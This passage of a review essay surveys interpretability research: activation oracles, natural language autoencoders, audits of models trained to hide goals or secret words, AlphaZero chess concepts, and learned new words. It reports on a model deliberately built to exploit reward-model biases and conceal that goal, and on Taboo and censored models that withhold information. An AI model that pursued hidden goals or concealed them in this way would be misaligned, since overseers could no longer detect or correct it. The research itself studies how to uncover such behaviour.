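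The oracles did better at explaining why a model stops mid-reasoning and changes course. To test whether this was text inversion, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning so that the model changed course for a different reason, but kept the tokens the oracle read the same. In one case, the model checked that 17 × 23 = 391 using an algebraic identity in the original reasoning and the last digit in the edited version. The oracle correctly changed its answer, but the words "units digit" came just before the activations it read. In every case where the oracle correctly changed its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before those activations.

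An oracle's answers can also come from what it learned in training rather than from the activations it receives. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about Chinese models that have learned about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests but refuse to discuss them or give false answers. The oracle revealed some of the censored facts. But it was a retrained copy of the Chinese model, so it had already learned those facts, and on some prompts it revealed more when it received no activations. The retraining had apparently weakened the censorship.

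Oracles still detected some things that the text did not show. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the oracle detected a change before it was visible in the model's writing. Given four possible reasons for a change of course, the oracle also chose the right one in 66 per cent of 15 cases, compared with 47 per cent for a language model that saw only the words.

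Some of the faults seem fixable. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on text written by the target model, improved the questions and supplied activations from more layers. The new oracles' answers were less vague and contained fewer invented details, but the oracles were only marginally better at extracting information.

### An audit of a model with a hidden goal

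Planted secrets give experimenters labels they otherwise lack. If they train a model to hide something, they know the answer even though the conversation does not show it. A reader that only reconstructs what a person would conclude from the conversation should therefore fail.

In the most elaborate example, Anthropic built a model whose hidden goal was to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies during training. Anthropic then gave the model and a sample of its training data to four teams that did not know about the goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reused the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, to test NLAs.

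The planted knowledge came from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes with chocolate higher and advice to see a doctor lower. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

In the new audit, the investigator was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the run, use an NLA, use a sparse autoencoder or search the training data. A run succeeded if the investigator's report established that the target knew its habits were documented biases of reward models, not just that it had habits such as putting chocolate in recipes.

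Machine Herald (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for audits in which the investigator had no access to the training data. The investigator succeeded in fewer than 3 per cent of runs without an NLA and in 12 to 15 per cent with one. This is a large relative improvement, but at least 85 per cent of the audits with an NLA still failed. In a typical success, the investigator asked for a recipe, received one that included chocolate, and read NLA texts describing this as a known reward-model bias. The NLA did not help the investigator find more of the individual habits.

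The NLA also helped when investigators could search all the training data. They did even better when they could search only the pretraining text, the large body of text from which the model first learned. In that case, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, so the NLA didn't help. When they had all the data, they mainly searched the later training stages, which didn't contain those documents. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any of these conditions.

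The choice of layer mattered a lot. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs for the usual layer, two-thirds of the way through, mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor without that earlier work could easily have chosen the later layer and found the biases but not their cause.

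A version of the memory problem also applies here, because the researchers started the NLA from the target model itself, as they would in a real audit. The verbalizer therefore already contained the planted knowledge, even though its own training text did not. It could have supplied the Oxford study from memory when the activation held only a vague trace. This does little harm to the test, because any knowledge the verbalizer inherited is also in the target. But it weakens any claim that the target was representing the study when it added the chocolate.

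### A word the model never says

Each Taboo model has a simpler secret, a single word such as "moon" that it hints at but never outputs. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each with its own word. The models' training data did not contain these words, so the models had to infer them from the hints. The oracle was trained only on the original Gemma, but it named the word in 21 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

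The oracle also beat such methods on a model that secretly follows encoded instructions, by 59 to 52 per cent. But clever prompting, which doesn't involve looking inside the model, revealed its secret more often than the oracle did.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the released NLAs on twelve Taboo models, made by training four base models to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". They generated the NLA's text for every token in the conversations. This text contained the secret word for 14 to 27 per cent of tokens, depending on the model.

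A comparison between the three versions of each base model ruled out text inversion. The chat template and the user's message were identical for all three and contained none of the secret words. At the token positions of this shared text, the NLA named the model's own word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another version's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. The verbalizer cannot have memorized the secret either, because the verbalizer came from the base model, which had never been trained to hide a word. The result is therefore clearer evidence of reading activations than the reward-bias audit, although the secret is much simpler.

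Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for the secret in what training had changed. For the same input and position, they subtracted the original model's activation from that of the Taboo model,

Δ = h(Taboo) − h(original)

and gave Δ to the original model's verbalizer. What the two models have in common should cancel, leaving mostly the effect of the Taboo training.

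A verbalizer trained only on whole activations might not be able to interpret a difference between activations, so the researchers first tried sums such as king − man + woman, which should give queen. At the position of the word itself, the verbalizer's texts included the expected word 80 to 87 per cent of the time and rarely included the subtracted one. The method also recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models, and training the NLA on such differences improved the results on models it had not been trained on.

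Extra training can also make a reader worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested oracles that had been given further training centred on a particular hidden word, and found that they became bad at naming that word and were usually confident in their wrong answers. It also reports that an ordinary oracle could still name the word from the same activations, and that a linear classifier could find it inside the failing oracle.

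### From planted secrets to ordinary knowledge

These tests show that some readers can recover information that is absent from the conversation. Whether they could also recover knowledge a model picked up in ordinary training depends on how much that knowledge resembles a planted secret.

One difference is how easy the secret is to detect. In the work of Blasi Núñez and colleagues, the most informative positions came before the user's message. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the trace left by the Taboo training at those positions was present whatever the user asked. Knowledge of how to fool a particular camera, by contrast, might show up only when a plan involves that camera.

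Experimenters can make the mark fainter by mixing the secret with other training. Karvonen and colleagues did this by using models whose training data was 90 per cent ordinary chat, and their oracle still found some of the words. Less specific changes are harder to read. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested models trained to give harmful advice about money, medicine or sport, and the NLA did worse on these than the best existing methods of comparing two models. Comparing models also requires a copy from before the change. If a model learned something gradually throughout pretraining, an earlier copy would differ in many other ways.

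The tasks in Jakkli and colleagues' study are closer to ordinary knowledge, because nobody had planted the state that the oracle had to report. The oracles scored near chance on them, as did NLAs in Denamganaï's test of whether a hint had caused an answer. This suggests that success on planted secrets carries over poorly, at least to facts about why a model is doing something. The comparison is loose, because the studies used different target models and the Taboo word may be more prominent in the activations than the cause of an answer.

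Readers have also succeeded outside tests with planted secrets. NLA texts about models that replied in Russian led researchers to faulty training examples. But a reader's successes become known only when someone can confirm them by other means, and nobody knows how many similar facts it missed.

Training readers on many planted secrets might teach them to report secrets in general. ARC considered a similar plan, training reporters in simulated worlds where the truth is known, but objected that a reporter might translate honestly there and still predict what a human would say in the real world. More varied secrets would make this less likely, but experimenters can plant only what they can think of. The secrets in these tests (a word, a user's gender and a list of biases) all have names in English, so the tests don't show how a reader would handle a concept that has no name.

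## Chess concepts from AlphaZero that had no human name

If a model's concept has no human name, unlike a planted secret such as "moon", there is nothing on the human side to match it to. This is a deeper problem than matching two languages whose word vectors are arranged differently. The best-studied candidates for unnamed concepts come from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

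AlphaZero learned many concepts that chess players already had. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that simple predictors could recover them from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that players lack. A study of another strong chess network suggests that such concepts might be in the deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues could read human concepts such as control of the centre from that network's early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent.

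### Finding a concept behind a plan

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that plays out possible continuations. For any position, the search gives the line AlphaZero chose and other lines it rated lower. Schut and colleagues assume that there is a reason for the choice, and that the network represents some concept more strongly along the chosen line than along a lower-rated one.

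Write z⁺ₜ for the network's activation after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for its activation after t moves of the inferior line. The method looks for the vector v that

minimises |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose activations have three numbers. The chosen line passes through (2, 1, 5) and (3, 1, 4), and the inferior one through (1, 1, 5) and (1, 2, 6). Subtracting the inferior line's activations from the chosen line's gives (1, 0, 0) and (2, −1, −2). A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality, so in practice the vector's dot product with each difference must be at least some margin, say 1. Both (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, −1) meet that margin, and the method picks (1, 0, 0) because the absolute values of its entries have a smaller sum.

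The layers that Schut and colleagues used have 16,384 numbers each, far more than the positions in a line of play, so very many vectors fit the same line. Adding inferior lines that branch off at later moves rules out some of them. Preferring a small sum narrows down much of what remains, but AlphaZero's actual reasons need not be simple in this sense.

A vector found from one position may also not apply to any other. Schut and colleagues searched for more positions in which the same vector separates the chosen line from an inferior one, and tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from them. The earlier version picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate vectors.

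Schut and colleagues then filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games could rebuild v more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

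The novelty filter measures how AlphaZero's network represents human games, not what players know. A grandmaster could understand an idea that rarely comes up in play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, and think the novelty is often in how AlphaZero combines them.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster who tried it moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreats to e3. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

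The difference matters a few moves later. After some exchanges, a Black knight jumps to g4. White takes it with a pawn, which lets a Black bishop capture White's queen, and White then takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up 9 points for 6. But Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn on h6, and White stands better. If the pawn were still on h7, White would have a losing position.

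A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move that prepares, among other things, to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and later called the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues can explain each plan in ordinary chess terms, but they admit that it is unclear what the two have in common from AlphaZero's perspective. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, often by improving piece placement, but that description would fit a great deal of good chess.

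### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four of the world's top grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each player studied three or four concepts, different for each player, in three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles per concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and continuations.
3. The player solved four new puzzles per concept.

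The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came first and which came last. They didn't tell the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The players had a fixed time to learn the concepts, and the researchers asked them to summarise their thinking in each phase.

| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
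| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The published table lists a gain of only 6 points for the fourth player, apparently because it treats 7 of 15 as 7 of 16. The players' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. On the concept with the bishop move, the player's score rose from none of four puzzles to two of four.

This procedure tests a translation without putting it into words. A player who has learned the concept from the examples should find AlphaZero's move in new positions that nobody has explained. The new puzzles are a held-out test, as the tripod tablet was for Linear B, so memorising the earlier answers doesn't help. But nobody can inspect what the player has learned, and two players could learn different rules that give the same moves in four puzzles.

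The evidence that the players learned anything is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3. If the ten concepts that changed were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11 per cent of the time.

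Even if the players did improve, the concepts may not be the reason. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, and they mention that the later puzzles may have been easier. Studying AlphaZero's moves may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with top players, who routinely look for such moves. But Go players have improved since superhuman programs began to play unconventional moves, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, even though no one extracted concepts for them.

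The experiment with the student network did have a control group, which trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students that trained on a concept's positions did better than the control group on new positions of the same kind. They also did better on random positions, so a concept's examples seem to teach some chess that is not specific to the concept. A study of human players could separate this general improvement from learning the concept by testing each player on concepts that only another player had studied.

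### Training a new word

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to convey the concepts without naming them. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for such concepts, so that people can combine them with other words, as they combine "house" with "boat". They also hope that new words will prevent the common mistake of assuming that a model's concept matches a human one. For example, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron, although its concept may differ from the human concept of sentiment.

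To train a word, researchers add one new vector to a language model's vocabulary. They collect questions with two answers each, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't, and add a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap. Let g be the increase in the log-probability of the first answer since training began, and g′ the increase for the second. Training changes only the new vector, to lower

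−log σ(β(g − g′)) − log σ(βg)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant. The first term falls when the answer with the concept gains more than the other one. The second falls when that answer becomes more likely in absolute terms.

Hewitt and colleagues also had Google's small model Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma's scores for the results averaged 3.8 out of 5. When they asked for "extremely not" good answers, the average fell to 3.2, although the training had never included "not". One such request, for a tiramisu recipe, produced a refusal that warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among the answers Gemma scored lowest, so the researchers could use the word to learn something about how Gemma scores answers.

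### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven behaviours and then asked Gemma to explain the words. For a word trained on wrong answers, Gemma described "a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

A fluent explanation may be false, so the researchers put it in place of the word in the prompt and measured whether the model behaved in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples that the explanation closes:

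(score with the explanation − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

The table shows percentages for four of the seven behaviours. Gemini, a stronger model, wrote the long explanations by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word.

| Trained behaviour | New word | Long explanation | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
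| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Average of all seven | 92 | 83 | 25 |

Some synonyms worked for no obvious reason. In an early experiment with one-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65 per cent of the gap to a one-sentence answer. The same request cut a Gemini model's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An English word in an explanation may thus affect a model in ways its dictionary meaning does not suggest.

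Plug-in evaluation is a stronger check than judging whether an explanation sounds plausible, because it is an intervention. But it measures only one property of the behaviour. The long explanation for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words or characters. Following it certainly makes answers wrong, but the score does not show whether the new word means that or something closer to "plausible but false". Gemini may also have described how Gemma's replies looked instead of what Gemma wrote about the word. The researchers suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma used often in its replies.

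Models sometimes fail to explain a learned vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that a model often answers with a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant". The remedy is to sample many explanations and keep those that best reproduce the training data when used as prompts. Even then, the vector may contribute little to an explanation's performance. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a written prompt derived from learned vectors scored 12.5 on detecting objects in images, while the vectors themselves scored 14.7. A prompt produced by the same procedure without the vectors scored 12.2.

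### Are existing words enough?

On average, the long explanations did nearly as well as the new words, which gives some support to the view that existing words are enough. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) ran a separate test on the model Mistral 7B in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. For short answers, a plain English instruction closed 95 per cent of the gap, the same as a new word. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 86 per cent and the new word 69 per cent. Using both new words together closed only 23 per cent of the gap for child-friendliness. When asked to explain the child-friendly word, the model sometimes invented other words, such as "poornessily".

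These comparisons favour English, because the researchers generated the training answers from English descriptions of the behaviours. A concept that people cannot easily describe is a better test of whether new words are needed. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained one word on answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with this word in the prompt, compared with 28 per cent with five examples instead. The researchers do not report an English explanation that works as well as the new word.

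A new word may also need an existing concept to refer to. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes training one word on definitions of the Eiffel Tower and another for an invented tower in Montevideo. The first captured the intended concept. The second conveyed the general idea of a famous tower, but the model placed it sometimes in Montevideo and sometimes in Buenos Aires.

Chess is a harder test for ordinary language. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked eight language models why the chess engine Stockfish prefers one move to another. The models had to answer with a property of the board that is true after the better move and false after the worse one, written as a short program. Press and Golubev then tested each property on unseen positions that followed the better move, positions that followed the worse move, and positions where the better move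 had been played but a later mistake had lost the advantage. A property's score is its lowest accuracy across these three kinds of position, so a property that is true of every board scores zero.

When asked directly, the models averaged between 3 and 17 per cent. Many of the properties they gave were surface details, such as the square a queen stood on. Scores rose to between 17 and 30 per cent when the models first collected properties that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and the method then chose the most relevant. Picking the best property from any model for each position would have given 66 per cent. This figure is inflated because the picks rely on the test results, but it suggests that part of the problem is choosing the right description rather than lacking the words for it. Even a high score would not show that the engine uses the property.

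Existing words are enough to explain the solution to each of AlphaZero's puzzles. For example, the bishop goes to g5 to provoke a pawn move that makes a later sacrifice work. But nobody has written a description that covers both puzzles and also picks out AlphaZero's move in a third. A new word would not supply that description by itself, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. Players would still have to learn the word from examples.

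Players might learn more from examples they can explore interactively. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that models teach people through conversation and adapt to what each person already knows. Schut and colleagues suggest a similar approach for chess, in which players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. A player who preferred the bishop on e3 could then try the queen sacrifice with Black's pawn still on h7 and see why it loses.
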